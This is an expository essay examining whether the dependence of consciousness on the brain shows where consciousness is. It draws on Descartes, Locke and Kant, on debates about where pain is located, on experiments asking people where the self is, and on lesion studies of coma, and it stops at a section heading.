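# Does the mind's dependence on the brain show where consciousness is? Evidence from brain injury, brain removal and transplants

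## The argument from brains and toes

Philosophers of mind and neurologists have long asked where in the body consciousness is, if it is anywhere. Consciousness means having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red, whether or not one can report them. A dreamer, for example, has experiences but can't tell anyone about them at the time, while a stone presumably has no experiences.

Much of the discussion starts from the contrast between losing a toe and damaging the brain. A person who loses a toe limps for a while and may be quite upset, but still sees, remembers and feels as before, and their family still recognises them as the same person. A brain lesion (localised damage to tissue by injury, disease or surgery) no bigger than a toe can take away part of a person's sight or memory, alter their character, or end consciousness altogether, depending on where it falls. Some brain lesions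 have no noticeable effect. People could see this contrast before modern neurology. Gennaro and Fishman (2015), in *The Argument from Brain Damage Vindicated*, remark that even centuries ago a person would much rather have taken a blow to the leg than to the head.

From this contrast one can build an argument in five steps:

1. Brain damage changes or ends mental life in ways that losing or replacing toes, limbs and other organs does not.
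2. So consciousness depends on the brain and not on those parts.
3. Consciousness is located in what it depends on in this way.
4. So it is in the brain and not in the toes or the rest of the body.
5. A person goes where that person's consciousness goes, and so goes with the brain.

In step (2), saying that the mind depends on a part of the body means that changing or stopping that part changes or stops the mind. This is a claim about the effects of interventions such as strokes, accidents and surgery. Where the mind is located is a separate question, and people who agreed about those effects have given opposite answers to it.

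### Descartes and the amputated foot

The seventeenth-century French philosopher René Descartes took the fact that losing a limb leaves the mind whole as evidence for a soul. In the *Sixth Meditation*, he argued that any body can be divided, at least in thought, but that he could find no parts in his own mind. He did not count willing, understanding and sensing as parts, because one and the same mind does all three. Although the mind seemed to him united with the whole body, he wrote that if someone cuts off a foot or an arm, "nothing has thereby been taken away from the mind". He concluded that mind and body are completely different things.

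The amputee's case supports much less than that. It counts against the view that the mind is spread through the body, with a share in every part, but not against the view that the mind is a process in the brain, since on that view too losing a foot removes nothing from the mind. Descartes also wrote of "any other part of the body", but the brain is a part of the body, and cutting pieces out of it often does take something away. He could answer that the patient has lost a power the mind exercised through that piece of brain, not a piece of the mind. But then the example of the foot no longer supports the argument, which has to rely on introspection alone to establish that the mind has no parts.

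Descartes himself treated the brain as special. A few lines after mentioning the foot in the *Sixth Meditation*, he says that only the brain, or perhaps one small part of it, acts on the mind immediately, whatever the condition of the rest of the body. In the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), he wrote that the soul has its "principal seat in the brain" and has sensory awareness only there. His reasons resemble modern ones and already amount to most of step (2). As SparkNotes summarises them, some diseases affect only the brain and still abolish sensation, a blocked nerve stops sensation even when the brain and sense organ are healthy, and people feel pain in limbs they have lost.

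Descartes did not accept that the soul is therefore located in the brain. He argued in *The Passions of the Soul* that the soul has no size or shape, so we cannot properly place it in one part of the body to the exclusion of the others. It is joined to the whole body but exercises its functions more particularly in a small gland in the middle of the brain, now known as the pineal gland. He chose this gland because the other parts of the brain come in pairs, as eyes and ears do, while we have only a single thought of a thing at a time. He reasoned that the images from the two eyes must therefore combine somewhere before they reach the soul, and he could find no other place where this could happen. Three centuries later, researchers found that the gland secretes the hormone melatonin. Surgically removing it does not appear to disrupt the interaction between mind and body, so by the standard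 of step (1), the pineal gland is in the same category as the toes.

Descartes observed that a person feels pain when the body is damaged, rather than just seeing the damage as a sailor sees that a ship needs repair. He took this as a sign that mind and body are so closely intermingled that they form a unit. In his view, the mind has no location, is united with the whole body, and interacts with it through the head.

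Many modern writers take brain damage as a reason to place the mind in the brain. Materialists, who think the mind is physical, typically hold that conscious activity just is certain patterns of neural activity, and that activity has a location. Gennaro and Fishman lean towards this view. But they rest their case on a weaker claim, the dependence thesis, which says that a functioning brain is "at minimum, necessary" for conscious experience. They defend this thesis at length against believers in an afterlife. As they point out, property dualists can accept it too, because property dualists think experiences have non-physical features that depend entirely on a working brain. So even firm defenders of step (2) do not treat it as settling what consciousness is or where it is.

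### The lamp and the power station

One thing can depend on another without being in the same place. Suppose a bedroom lamp gets all its current from a power station thirty miles away. When the station shuts down, the light goes out. The light depends on the station in the sense used in step (2), but it is in the bedroom.

A necessary condition for something is one without which it does not occur. The station is necessary for the light from this lamp, and so are the cable, the switch and the bulb. A sufficient condition guarantees that the thing occurs. The station is not sufficient, because it can run without lighting the lamp if the bulb is broken. The station, cable, switch and bulb are sufficient together if they all work and the switch is closed. Knowing which conditions are necessary or sufficient does not show where the light is, because these terms concern only whether there is light.

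To locate consciousness, we have to ask what it consists of. A constituent of consciousness is part of a conscious experience and not merely a cause of it. A background condition is something consciousness needs in order to occur but that is not part of it. When a lamp shines, for example, the glow in the bulb is a constituent of the shining, while the turbine in a power station thirty miles away is a background condition.

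If the heart stops and nothing takes over its work, consciousness soon stops too, so in the plain sense of "depends", consciousness depends on the heart just as it depends on the brain. The word "replacing" in step (1) is meant to exclude the heart. A patient with a donor heart is still conscious, which suggests that consciousness needed circulating blood and not that particular heart. But replacement is a weaker test than it looks, because the light is in a light bulb even though the bulb can be replaced.

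The pattern of failures is more informative. If lesions at different points in the brain remove different kinds of experience and spare the rest, they are more like smears of paint on a light bulb, which each cast a shadow in one place, than like a fault at the power station, which dims every lamp on the line. The most charitable reading of "in this way" in step (3) is probably that it refers to this close and detailed dependence, in which particular changes in the tissue go with particular changes in experience.

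Consciousness can depend closely and in detail on a part of the body without being located there. A coloured shade changes a lamp's light in a specific way but produces none, and a tiny fault in a switch can leave a room dark even though the light was never in the switch. Similarly, if a small lesion ends consciousness, it does not follow that consciousness was in the destroyed tissue. This applies within the brain as well as to the rest of the body, since some parts of the brain may be more like switches than bulbs.

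Step (4) also denies that consciousness is in the toes or the rest of the body, and this denial needs its own support. Amputees remain conscious, so toes are not necessary for consciousness in general. But a toe might still, in principle, be a constituent of some experiences while it is on the foot. Similarly, an orchestra can play without its triangle player, but when the player is there, the triangle's sound is part of the performance.

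Philosophers with different views about where consciousness is located mostly accept the distinction between its causes and its constituents. *Minding the Body* (Hanna, 2011) discusses the philosopher Andy Clark's warning that one thing can causally drive another without being part of it. Clark thinks that signals from the body drive experience, but that the machinery of experience is probably all in the brain or the central nervous system. Hanna disagrees, and takes consciousness to involve all the vital systems of the living body, out to the skin and no further. But Hanna also denies that consciousness includes everything it causally requires, which would include many things outside the body.

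Hanna quotes Descartes's remark about the foot with some approval, for a third purpose. On Hanna's view, the particular flesh of a foot does not matter to the mind, provided that something with the same causal powers replaces it. If nothing does, losing a limb would also change the mind. That is hard to reconcile with step (1), at least as most people would understand it, although an amputee's mental life could surely change in some respects without the kind of loss that brain damage can cause.

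The argument therefore depends mostly on step (3), which combines two claims. The first is that an experience is where its constituents are, just as a football match is where the players and the ball are. This will seem nearly obvious to anyone who thinks of consciousness as a process in space. Descartes would reject it, because he held that the soul takes up no space and has no parts. The second claim is that when an experience depends closely and in detail on something, this is good evidence that the thing is one of its constituents. This is an inference to the best explanation, and it could fail in a particular case even if it usually holds.

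### From consciousness to the person

Step (5) is the first to concern what makes someone the same person over time. The English philosopher John Locke gave the classic case for the first half of this step in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. He held that a hand is part of a person's self while it is attached, because the person feels its heat and cold and cares what happens to it. Once it is cut off, he thought, it is no more part of the self than the remotest piece of matter, and the person is the same person as before.

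Locke then reversed the case. Suppose a surgeon cuts off a little finger and the consciousness goes with the finger, not the rest of the body. Locke held that the finger would then be the person. It would have to accept what the whole body had done the day before as its own actions, and if the body then acquired a separate consciousness, that would be no concern of the finger's.

Locke's statement is conditional. He did not believe that consciousness goes with a finger, or claim here that it goes with the brain. He left open whether the thinking thing is material or spiritual, because on his account the answer made no difference to who someone is. To reach step (5), one has to replace the finger in his example with the brain, as philosophers have done with imagined brain transplants. That substitution requires step (4), the claim that consciousness is in the brain, but step (4) is not enough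 to justify it.

Locke distinguished the person from the "man", by which he meant the living human animal. On his account, the same man exists as long as the same life continues in an organised body, even as the body's matter is replaced. Someone who thinks that each of us is that animal can agree that consciousness is in the brain and still deny that we would go with our brain if it were transplanted, just as a donor doesn't go with a donated kidney.

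The word "consciousness" also changes meaning during the argument. In the first four steps it means having experiences. For Locke it also includes a person's connection to the past, so that the same self extends back as far as present consciousness can reach to earlier thoughts and actions. A patient who still feels pain and sees red but has permanently lost every memory from before an illness is clearly conscious. It is harder to say whether this is the person who fell ill, and on Locke's account the answer may well be no. The phrase "that person's consciousness" in step (5) therefore assumes some account of what makes later experiences belong to the same person as earlier ones. Finding where in the body experiences occur would not provide that account.

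### From the toe to the cortex

The brain has several parts, and an argument for placing consciousness in one of them does not automatically apply to the others. The cerebrum, which has two halves, fills most of the skull, and the cerebral cortex is its folded outer layer. The thalamus, deep in the middle of the brain, passes signals from the senses to the cortex. The brainstem connects these structures with the spinal cord. The cerebellum lies behind the brainstem, receives information about the position of muscles and joints, and helps coordinate movement. The spinal cord runs inside the backbone down to the lower back. The brain and spinal cord make up the central nervous system, and the peripheral nerves are the bundles of fibres that link it with the skin, muscles and internal organs.

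When someone stubs a toe, the blow sets off electrical impulses in nerve endings there. The impulses travel up the foot and leg along fibres, each of which belongs to a single nerve cell, or neuron. The cell body, which keeps the neuron alive, sits beside the spinal cord in a swelling on a nerve root called a dorsal root ganglion. The medical reference work StatPearls (2026) compares the ganglion in size to a tiny peanut. A single fibre leaves the cell body and forks, with one branch running to the toe and the other into the spinal cord. Some pain fibres are fast and signal the injury at once. Others are slower and contribute to the deeper, more diffuse pain that follows.

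For pain, the first neuron passes the signal to a second in the grey matter of the spinal cord. King's College London's *Spino-thalamic tract* describes how the second neuron's fibre crosses to the opposite side of the cord, climbs through the lowest part of the brainstem and ends in the thalamus. A third neuron carries the signal to the somatosensory cortex, which handles sensation from the body, so the signal from a blow to the left toe arrives in the right half of the brain. Fibres for fine touch take another path and can run unbroken up the back of the cord to the brainstem, so in an adult one cell may stretch well over a metre, from the toe almost to the base of the skull. Descartes had the course of the nerves roughly right, through calf, thigh, back and neck, but he thought they worked by pulling, like cords.

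A toe therefore holds nerve endings and fibres, but not the cell bodies of its sensory neurons. This makes the comparison in step (1) uneven. Amputating a toe removes the far ends of some neurons and leaves their cell bodies in place beside the spine, whereas cutting out a toe's volume of cortex destroys whole cells and their connections to one another. StatPearls gives up to 15,000 neurons for a ganglion that serves a limb, and *Is TREM2 a Stretch*, a 2025 review, gives as many as 70,000 for a human ganglion, while the brain has tens of billions. A defender of the argument can reply that losing a toe is harmless precisely because the toe lacks what the brain has. Even so, the toe's harmless loss tells us little about what would follow from losing nervous tissue elsewhere outside the skull, such as in the spinal cord. The neurons that served the toe may also stay active after it has gone.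 After a nerve injury, cells in the ganglion can begin to fire on their own, which may be one reason why some people still feel pain in a body part they no longer have.

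## What it means for an experience to be in the toe

Suppose someone stubs their left big toe in the kitchen. If you ask them where the pain is, they will say it's in the toe. A neurologist who traces the signal may say it's in the right half of the brain. If somebody upstairs hears the yelp and asks where the person in pain is, the answer is "in the kitchen". All of these answers could be true, because "in" has a different meaning in each.

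The walker gives the felt location, which is where the sensation seems to be. The neurologist gives the location of the process that makes up the experience. "In the kitchen" gives the location of the subject, meaning whoever has the experience. The subject seems to be a whole human being, extending from head to foot, but some philosophers have placed the subject somewhere much smaller, and others have denied that it has a location at all. The blow that caused the pain also has a location. Here that is the toe too, so it is easy to confuse the location of the cause with the felt location.

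Step (4) of the argument about brains and toes is a claim about the process. Nobody refutes it by pointing out that toes hurt.

Pain scientists sometimes mix these meanings too. Aydede (2019), in *What is a pain in a body part?*, discusses the International Association for the Study of Pain's definition of pain at the time, which described it as an unpleasant experience. A note to the definition describes pain as always a psychological state, and also as "unquestionably a sensation in a part or parts of the body". Read literally, this puts a psychological state in the toe. Aydede doubts that any clinician believes that, and mentions preliminary survey results that support the doubt. Aydede rejects the idea because toes lack the complex organisation of a brain. That reason is plausible, but it relies on a claim about what experiences require, which we can't check by attending to how a sore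 toe feels.

### Pain in a missing foot

Descartes explained in the *Sixth Meditation* how someone can feel pain in a foot when nothing is wrong with the foot. He compared the nerve to a cord running from the foot to the brain. Pulling the cord anywhere along its length moves the brain end in the same way, even if the foot end stays still. So if something disturbs the nerve in the calf or the back, the same motion reaches the brain as when the foot is hurt, and the person feels pain in the foot. Descartes thought this arrangement sensible on the whole, because the motion usually does start in the foot. Nerves don't work by pulling, but disturbing one partway along can still cause pain that is felt where the nerve ends.

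In the *Principles of Philosophy*, Descartes added the case of a girl with a diseased hand, whose eyes were covered whenever the surgeon visited because she could not bear to see his instruments. When gangrene set in, the surgeons amputated her arm at the elbow and put bandages in its place so that she would not notice. She still complained of pains, first in one finger of the missing hand and then in another. Descartes reasoned that the nerves that used to run to her hand now ended near the elbow, where something was moving them as the diseased fingers had.

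A phantom limb is a limb that a person feels but does not have. Most amputees feel one, at least for a time, and many find it painful. Damaged nerves in the stump may be partly responsible, as Descartes supposed, but they can't easily explain why some people feel a limb they never had. Ronald Melzack and colleagues (1997) studied 125 people who were born without a limb or lost one before the age of six. About a fifth of those born without the limb reported a phantom, as did about half of those who lost it early. Peter Brugger and colleagues (2000) examined a woman born without forearms or legs who had felt all four limbs for as long as she could remember. When the researchers applied magnetic pulses to the part of her cortex that normally handles touch and movement, she felt sensations in the phantom hand and fingers on the opposite side. Growing up among people with hands may have shaped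 what she felt or how she described it, but the sensations still seemed to her to be in fingers she had never had.

In referred pain, the body part that hurts exists, but the cause of the pain is elsewhere in the body. During a heart attack, for example, people often feel pain in the left arm. The usual explanation is that nerve fibres from the heart and the arm connect to the same neurons in the spinal cord. Activity in those neurons normally comes from the arm, so the pain feels as if it were there.

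Aydede describes a runner, John, whose undamaged toe hurts after a long run because of an inflamed nerve in his lower back. Aydede insists that John's pain is in his toe and that John has not mislocated it. John feels no pain in his back, and would truthfully tell a doctor so. The philosopher Michael Tye, whose view Noordhof sets out in *In pain*, thinks that a pain is a state that represents damage or disorder in some part of the body, and that referred and phantom pains represent it in the wrong place. Aydede and Tye disagree about whether John's pain involves an error, but both accept that someone can feel pain in a healthy toe.

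A person can therefore feel pain in a toe without having that toe. One could argue further that a phantom pain must be in the head, since the toe is missing, and that an ordinary toe pain must be there too, since it may feel exactly the same.

Phantom pain in a missing toe does not show that the pain is in the brain alone, because it could involve the stump, the nerve cell bodies beside the spine or the spinal cord, all of which an amputee still has. Nor does it rule out the toe being part of ordinary toe pain, because two experiences can feel alike without having the same constituents. Some philosophers, called disjunctivists, hold that a kettle is part of the experience of seeing it, even though someone who hallucinates a kettle may be unable to tell that experience from seeing a real one. Similarly, activity in the toe could be part of an ordinary toe pain even though phantom pains occur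 without it.

Phantom pains give some reason to doubt that the nerves of the toe are part of a pain felt there. If a pain felt in a missing toe can feel exactly like a pain in an intact one, then whatever the toe contributes to the feeling can also come from elsewhere, and it is simpler to suppose that both pains are made up of the same things. But this argument relies on simplicity, and someone with independent reasons for counting the toe's nerves as part of the pain need not accept it.

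### Whether an experience can be anywhere

One might doubt that experiences have locations at all. The American philosopher Jerome Shaffer used this doubt to challenge the identity theory, the view that mental events are brain events. In *Could Mental States Be Brain Processes?* (1961), he argued that if a thought is a brain process, it must occur where the process does, in a particular part of the brain. But it seems to make no sense to say that a thought occurs there, or in the foot, or anywhere else in the body. The thought and the process therefore appear to be different things.

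J. J. C. Smart, one of the founders of the identity theory, had already answered an objection of this kind in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959). The objection was that a movement in the brain can be swift or slow, straight or circular, but an experience of seeing yellow can't. Smart agreed that we have given no meaning to calling an experience swift or circular. But his theory claimed only that words for experiences and words for brain processes refer to the same things, not that they have the same meaning. If they do refer to the same things, we can adopt a convention for describing experiences in physical terms, which adds to our rules for using the words without breaking any. Shaffer himself allowed that we could adopt such a convention for location.

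This reply answers the objection but gives no evidence that experiences are in the brain. The convention amounts to locating an experience wherever its constituents are. Someone who thinks the nerves of the toe are among the constituents of a toe pain can adopt the same convention and conclude that the pain is partly in the toe.

Smart also answered the objection that nothing in the brain resembles what we experience. After looking at a bright lamp, a person may see an orange patch on the wall, called an after-image, but there is no orange patch in the brain. Smart replied that he was identifying the experience of having the after-image with a brain process, not the after-image itself. So in the kitchen case, we shouldn't expect a surgeon to find anything throbbing in the walker's cortex, though the walker's experience of a throbbing pain may be there. The throbbing seems to be in the toe,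 which is part of what the experience is like, but the experience itself could still take place somewhere else.

### Pains where people say they are

In *Pains and places*, John Hyman (2003) defends a view he admits is unpopular, that sensations of all sorts are generally where we say they are. If he says he has an itch in his left big toe, the itch is generally in that toe. He also holds that sensations are states of the sensitive parts of an animal's body, so a toe can itch but a toenail, which isn't sensitive, can't. On this view, a pain in the toe is the toe's hurting, which is a state of the toe rather than a small object inside it.

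If a pain is in a toe and the toe is in a shoe, it sounds wrong to say that the pain is in the shoe, but this doesn't show that the pain isn't literally in the toe. Some philosophers infer that it does, because a coin in a sock is also in the drawer that holds the sock. But a crease in a sleeve certainly has a location, and when the sleeve is in a suitcase, it sounds almost as odd to say that there is a crease in the suitcase. Both sound odd because we don't describe a state of one thing as if it were a state of its container.

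It is harder to say what kind of state a toe is in when it hurts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a thought experiment against identifying pain with tissue damage, which seems the obvious candidate. If John's pain were identical to a torn tendon in his leg, a person with an intact leg, or no leg, could not have that kind of pain, however much it seemed to hurt. John would also still be in pain after taking a perfectly effective painkiller, as long as the tendon was torn, even though he felt nothing. Most people would reject both conclusions.

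Another possibility is that the toe has a painful quality that exists only while the person is aware of it. Aydede, who thinks Hyman may be sympathetic to this view, compares the quality to the spot of light a torch casts on a wall, which depends on the torch but is on the wall. Aydede grants that the view fits very well with how pain seems to the person who has it, but finds it fantastical as an account of what exists. The comparison also fails in an important way, because the torch's light strikes the wall and bounces off it, but nothing comparable need happen in the toe when an inflamed nerve in the back makes it hurt.

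The toe might instead hurt only in the sense that its owner has an experience about it, one that attributes a disorder to it. Nothing in the toe need have changed, just as nothing in a town need change for rain to be forecast there. Perceptualists hold a similar view, that to have a pain in a part of the body is to perceive that part as being a certain way. On such a view, "the pain is in my toe" can be true even if the experience that makes it true occurs entirely in the brain. Bain (2007), in *The location of pains*, defends a version of perceptualism against two of Hyman's objections. Those whom Gozzano (2019), in *Locating and Representing Pain*, calls experientialists go further. They say that pain is essentially an experience and that its location in the body is an illusion.

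Hyman starts from what people ordinarily say, but that may not favour one side as clearly as it seems to. *Pain priors, polyeidism, and predictive power* (2021) reports that some people think of pain as more in the mind and others as more in the body.

Wyller (2005), in *The Place of Pain in Life*, agrees with Hyman that pains are in the limbs that hurt, and not in their causes or effects. But he argues that the place of pain can still be consciousness, because consciousness may be in the limb too. A living organism continually produces its own parts, and Wyller takes this activity to be present in the limbs themselves. He thinks it provides a biological basis for a consciousness of pain that is "wholly present in organs that hurt". As it stands, this shows at most that toes are alive in the way that conscious creatures are, since the tissue of a toe goes on repairing itself under a general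 anaesthetic, when there is no pain.

In a 2006 reply, Hyman again described sensations as states of the sensitive parts of an animal's body. One can accept this view without accepting Wyller's, because the part that hurts need not be what is conscious. When the walker's toe hurts, the walker feels the pain. Hyman also discussed a remark by Immanuel Kant that goes further towards Wyller's view, because it places the subject in the toe along with the pain.

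### Kant's fingertip

In *Dreams of a Spirit-Seer* (*Träume eines Geistersehers, erläutert durch Träume der Metaphysik*, 1766), a half-mocking book about people who claim to see spirits, Kant supposes for the sake of argument that the human soul is a spirit and asks where in the physical world it is. He answers that his body is the one whose changes are his own changes, and that its place is his place. If someone then asks where in the body he is, he suspects a trick, because the question presupposes that the thinking self has a place distinct from the places of other parts of the body, and nobody is directly aware of any such place. So for the time being he keeps to common experience and says, "Where I feel, there I am." He says he is as immediately in his fingertip as in his head, and that when a corn hurts, he feels the pain at the end of his toes and not at some nerve in the brain.

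Kant adds that he would want a strict proof before dismissing the medieval scholastic doctrine that the soul is whole in the whole body and whole in each of its parts. Thomas Aquinas, for example, taught that the soul's essence is in every part of the body, but that some of its powers are only in particular parts, such as sight in the eye and hearing in the ear. The doctrine sounds paradoxical because we think of a thing in several places as having a piece in each. Kant answers that the soul's presence throughout a space shows only how far its activity extends, not that it has parts lying side by side.

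Amputation is no evidence against this doctrine. If the whole soul is in the toe and also everywhere else in the body, a surgeon who removes the toe removes one of the places where the soul was, but no part of the soul. Brain injury doesn't clearly refute the doctrine either, because a follower of Aquinas can borrow Descartes's answer that the patient has lost a power but no part of the soul. Since the doctrine is compatible with every possible injury, no injury gives it much support.

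Phantom limbs pose a problem for Kant's maxim. "Where I feel" can mean the place where a feeling seems to be or the place where it occurs. On the first reading, a woman who feels pain in her missing foot is partly in the empty air below her stump. On the second, Kant can no longer tell where he is from his sore toe. He does describe a rival theory that would explain the phantom foot. It holds that the soul sits in a tiny place in the brain, like a spider at the centre of its web. When the nerves strike the soul, it represents the impression as being in some distant part of the body. Kant thought any proof or refutation of this theory would be shallow at best.

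German philosophers of the time had worked out several positions on the matter. Heßbrüggen-Walter (2014), in *Our Soul in Place*, classifies them as kinds of "localism", because all of them accepted that the soul is present in space in some sense:

- Strong localists, such as Christian August Crusius and Martin Knutzen, thought that the soul occupies a place and keeps matter out of it.
- Christian Gabriel Fischer, an epistemic localist, thought that we can know only a limited amount about the soul's presence in space.
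- Georg Bernhard Bilfinger, a representational localist, thought that the soul merely represents itself as being in space.
- Virtual localists, among them the mathematician Leonhard Euler, thought that the soul acts in a region of space without truly being there.

According to Heßbrüggen-Walter, Kant wavered in 1766 between Fischer's position and Euler's. By 1770 Kant had settled on Euler's, which implies, as Descartes's does, that the soul is strictly speaking nowhere.

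Kant returned to the subject in the 1790s, when the anatomist Samuel Thomas Soemmerring claimed to have found the organ of the soul in the fluid of the brain's cavities. *Verbunden, nicht vermischt* (2021) recounts that Kant rejected the idea that the soul has a seat in the brain. He allowed it only a "virtual presence" there, and thought this left anatomists free to treat the search for the place where the senses come together as a purely physiological task. Much of modern neurology works in roughly this way. A neurologist can find out which parts of the brain a pain depends on without deciding where the person in pain is.

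### Asking people to point to themselves

Kant claimed that common experience gives the self no special place within the body. Several groups of psychologists have tested where people think the self is, and most participants favoured some parts of the body over others.

*Windows to the soul* (Starmans and Bloom, 2012) reports three experiments on when people judge an object to be closest to a person. In the first, as The New Republic describes it, 50 preschool children and 52 adults looked at cartoons of a girl called Mary with a fly near different parts of her body, and said in which pictures the fly was closest to her. Both age groups tended to choose the pictures with the fly near her eyes. If they had thought of the self as spread evenly through the body, a fly at her foot would have seemed as close to her as a fly at her nose. They also tended to judge objects closest to an alien when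 they were near its eyes, which were on its chest. Objects near the eyes but out of sight also counted as close, so people were not simply judging what the character could see.

Jakub Limanowski and Heiko Hecht (2011) asked 87 adults to mark the location of the self on human outlines and on rectangles containing organs, such as a heart and a brain, in varying positions. For the human outline, Discover's *Where Is Your Self?* reports a larger cluster of answers near the brain and a smaller one near the heart. According to The New Republic, 72 percent said the self is at a single point.

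Both of these experiments used drawings, but Alsmith and Longo (2014), in *Where exactly am I?*, had ten people stand in front of a pole with a metal pointer that could swing up and down. In half of the trials, the participants wore a blindfold and turned the pointer until it was "pointing directly at you". In the other half, they watched the experimenter turn it and said when to stop. Each person did 96 trials, with the pointer at four different heights and starting either straight up or straight down. The researchers discarded about a fifth of the trials because the camera had taken its picture too late. In the rest, people mostly chose the upper face or the upper torso, and their choice depended heavily on the starting position. They tended to stop the pointer at the face when it started at the top and at the chest when it started at the bottom.

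van der Veer, Alsmith and colleagues (2018), in *Where am I in virtual reality?*, repeated the task with 23 people in virtual reality headsets. This time 19 of them clearly preferred the upper face, and the starting direction made no significant difference. A few minutes later the same people took off the headsets and pointed to themselves on a printed outline of a body. More than half now chose the upper torso. How high a person pointed in one task did not significantly predict how high they pointed in the other. The researchers suggest that the headset may have drawn answers towards the face by hiding the rest of the body and pressing on the head.

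These judgements are weak evidence about where consciousness is. The process that makes up a person's experience presumably doesn't move from the head to the chest when a pointer swings up from below, or when the person takes off a headset. The answers also depend on the word used in the question. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a study in which people tended to put the self and the mind in the head but the soul in the chest. People's judgements about the alien also shifted down to its chest because of its eyes, which suggests that they were following the sense organs and not the brain.

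The position of the eyes can't fully explain why people locate the self in the head, since Alsmith and Longo mention an interview study in which blind Italians, like sighted ones, placed the self that perceives at the centre of the head. But adults have also heard that the brain does the thinking, and may be repeating that. Aristotle, who took the heart to be the centre of perception and emotion, would probably have placed the self in the chest.

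People don't feel their brains at work, so they could hardly detect the process directly. Brain tissue has no pain receptors, which is one reason surgeons can operate on it while the patient is awake. When a surgeon applies a weak current to the somatosensory cortex, the patient typically feels tingling in a hand or foot and nothing where the electrode is.

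## What brain injury removes and bodily injury leaves

Step (1) of the argument about brains and toes is that brain damage changes or ends mental life in ways that losing toes, limbs and other organs does not. Researchers may not damage a healthy person's brain to test this, so most of the evidence comes from people who have had strokes, tumours, accidents or surgery. A neurologist records what the patient can no longer do or feel and finds out where the damage is. Before brain scanners, neurologists often had to wait for an autopsy to locate the damage.

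### Inferring function from damage

Suppose a man has a stroke and can no longer see colours, though he still sees shapes. This is a single dissociation, because the damage removes one ability and spares another. It suggests that the damaged tissue was specialised for colour. But seeing colours may be more demanding than seeing shapes, in which case damage almost anywhere in the visual system would affect colour first, just as fading daylight makes small print illegible before headlines.

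A second patient who sees colours but not shapes would count strongly against this explanation. Together, the two patients would make a double dissociation. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment that produced a double dissociation in three cats. The researchers implanted small tubes in the cats' auditory cortex and chilled the tubes, because brain cells stop communicating below about 20 degrees Celsius. When they cooled an area towards the front, the cats became worse at telling where a sound came from but could still tell sounds apart. When they cooled an area further back, the cats became worse at telling sounds apart but could still tell where a sound came from.

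Someone who doubts step (1) could say that brain injuries are just more severe than lost toes, and that any severe enough injury ends consciousness. To answer this, we need cases where a small brain lesion ends consciousness while the rest of the body keeps working, and cases where a huge loss of bodily function leaves the person conscious.

| | Body spared | Body damaged or cut off |
|---|---|---|
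| Brain spared | Healthy person: conscious | Amputation, or a complete spinal cord injury in the neck: conscious |
| Brain damaged | Small lesion in the upper brainstem: coma | Brain and neck injured in the same crash: often unconscious, but the case alone doesn't show which injury is responsible |

The coma patient and the person with the neck injury form a double dissociation between consciousness and the working of the body below the neck, so the severity of the injury can't explain both cases.

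### Lesions that end consciousness

Neurologists distinguish being awake from being aware. *Different diseases, same circuits* (2025) defines coma as a profound disruption of both. Patients in a vegetative state are awake some of the time but show no signs of awareness, while those in a minimally conscious state show signs that come and go.

*A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* (Grady, Boes and Geerling, 2022) identifies the upper brainstem as the only place in the nervous system where a single, focal lesion can cause coma. Early evidence came from the Belgian physiologist Frédéric Bremer's experiments on cats in the 1930s. When Bremer cut between the brainstem and the spinal cord, the brain lost its nerve connections through the cord, but its electrical activity still alternated between sleeping and waking patterns. When he cut higher up, through the midbrain at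 the top of the brainstem, the activity changed to slow waves like those of sleep.

Bremer thought the brain needed sensation from the head to stay awake. Later experimenters separated the main nerve of the face from the brain in cats, while sparing more of the tissue behind it, and the cats did not fall into a coma. A second lesion further up caused a coma. The tissue important for wakefulness therefore seemed to be in the upper part of the pons, the middle section of the brainstem.

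Studies of patients point to much the same area. Parvizi and Damasio's *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma* (2003) examined nine people in comas after brainstem damage. Seven had damage on both sides of the tegmentum, the rear part of the brainstem, and in four the damage was in the pons alone. But strokes may often damage this area in people who stay conscious, so these patients need to be compared with others who did not fall into a coma.

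David Fischer and colleagues (2016) made that comparison by mapping 12 brainstem lesions that had caused coma and 24 that had not. They found a small area at the back of the upper pons where damage was associated with coma. The damage reached this area in 10 of the 12 coma patients and in only one of the others, according to Neuroscience News' *Insight Into the ‘Seat of Human Consciousness’*. The three exceptions suggest that the area's borders are imprecise or that other damage matters. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* (2025) treats coma as the result of combined injuries to a network, not of damage to one cluster of cells. Grady and colleagues add that nobody has yet identified which neurons in the area are necessary.

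Other researchers have traced where this part of the brainstem sends its signals. *Researchers Map Neural Connections Key to Wakefulness in the Human Brain* (Bertagnolli, 2024) describes how a team led by Brian Edlow and Hannah Kinney stained and scanned the brains of three organ donors who had died without neurological problems. They mapped connections between the brainstem, the thalamus and two other regions deep in the brain. Scans of 84 healthy volunteers then linked this network, through a hub in the midbrain, to areas that are most active when a person is awake but not doing a task.

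None of this shows that consciousness is in the pons. In Scientific American's *The Footprints of Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch compares the brainstem to a switch. Its neurons release chemicals that keep the cortex active, but Koch thinks these chemicals can't produce an experience on their own. People whose brainstem works but whose cortex is largely destroyed typically remain in a vegetative state. Koch says they feel nothing, but this is an inference from their behaviour, and some patients who seemed equally unresponsive have turned out to be aware.

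The cortex seems to have no such switch. Snider, Hsu and colleagues studied 171 American veterans who had survived penetrating head wounds in Vietnam (*Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem*, 2020). Of these, 64 had stayed conscious, 91 had lost consciousness for less than a day and 16 for longer. Large wounds and wounds on the left were more likely to cause unconsciousness, but they found no particular spot where damage made it more likely. The evidence is limited because few of the men had been unconscious for long, the researchers relied on field hospital records, and the scans were taken 35 years after the injuries.

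Snider and colleagues then used lesion network mapping to see, from scans of 1,000 healthy people, which other areas each damaged area normally works with. The wounds that caused unconsciousness tended to be in areas whose activity falls when activity in the rear brainstem rises. *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* (van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026) has since reported that the technique gives much the same map for very different disorders, and even for lesions placed at random. *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Voyles Askham, 2026) reports that two leading users of the technique, Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, have reanalysed their data and reply that proper statistical tests separate one disorder from another. Van den Heuvel doubts that any test can fix the problem. The dispute does not affect the finding that no single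 spot in the cortex was linked to unconsciousness, because Snider and colleagues reached it by an older method.

### Lesions that remove one kind of experience

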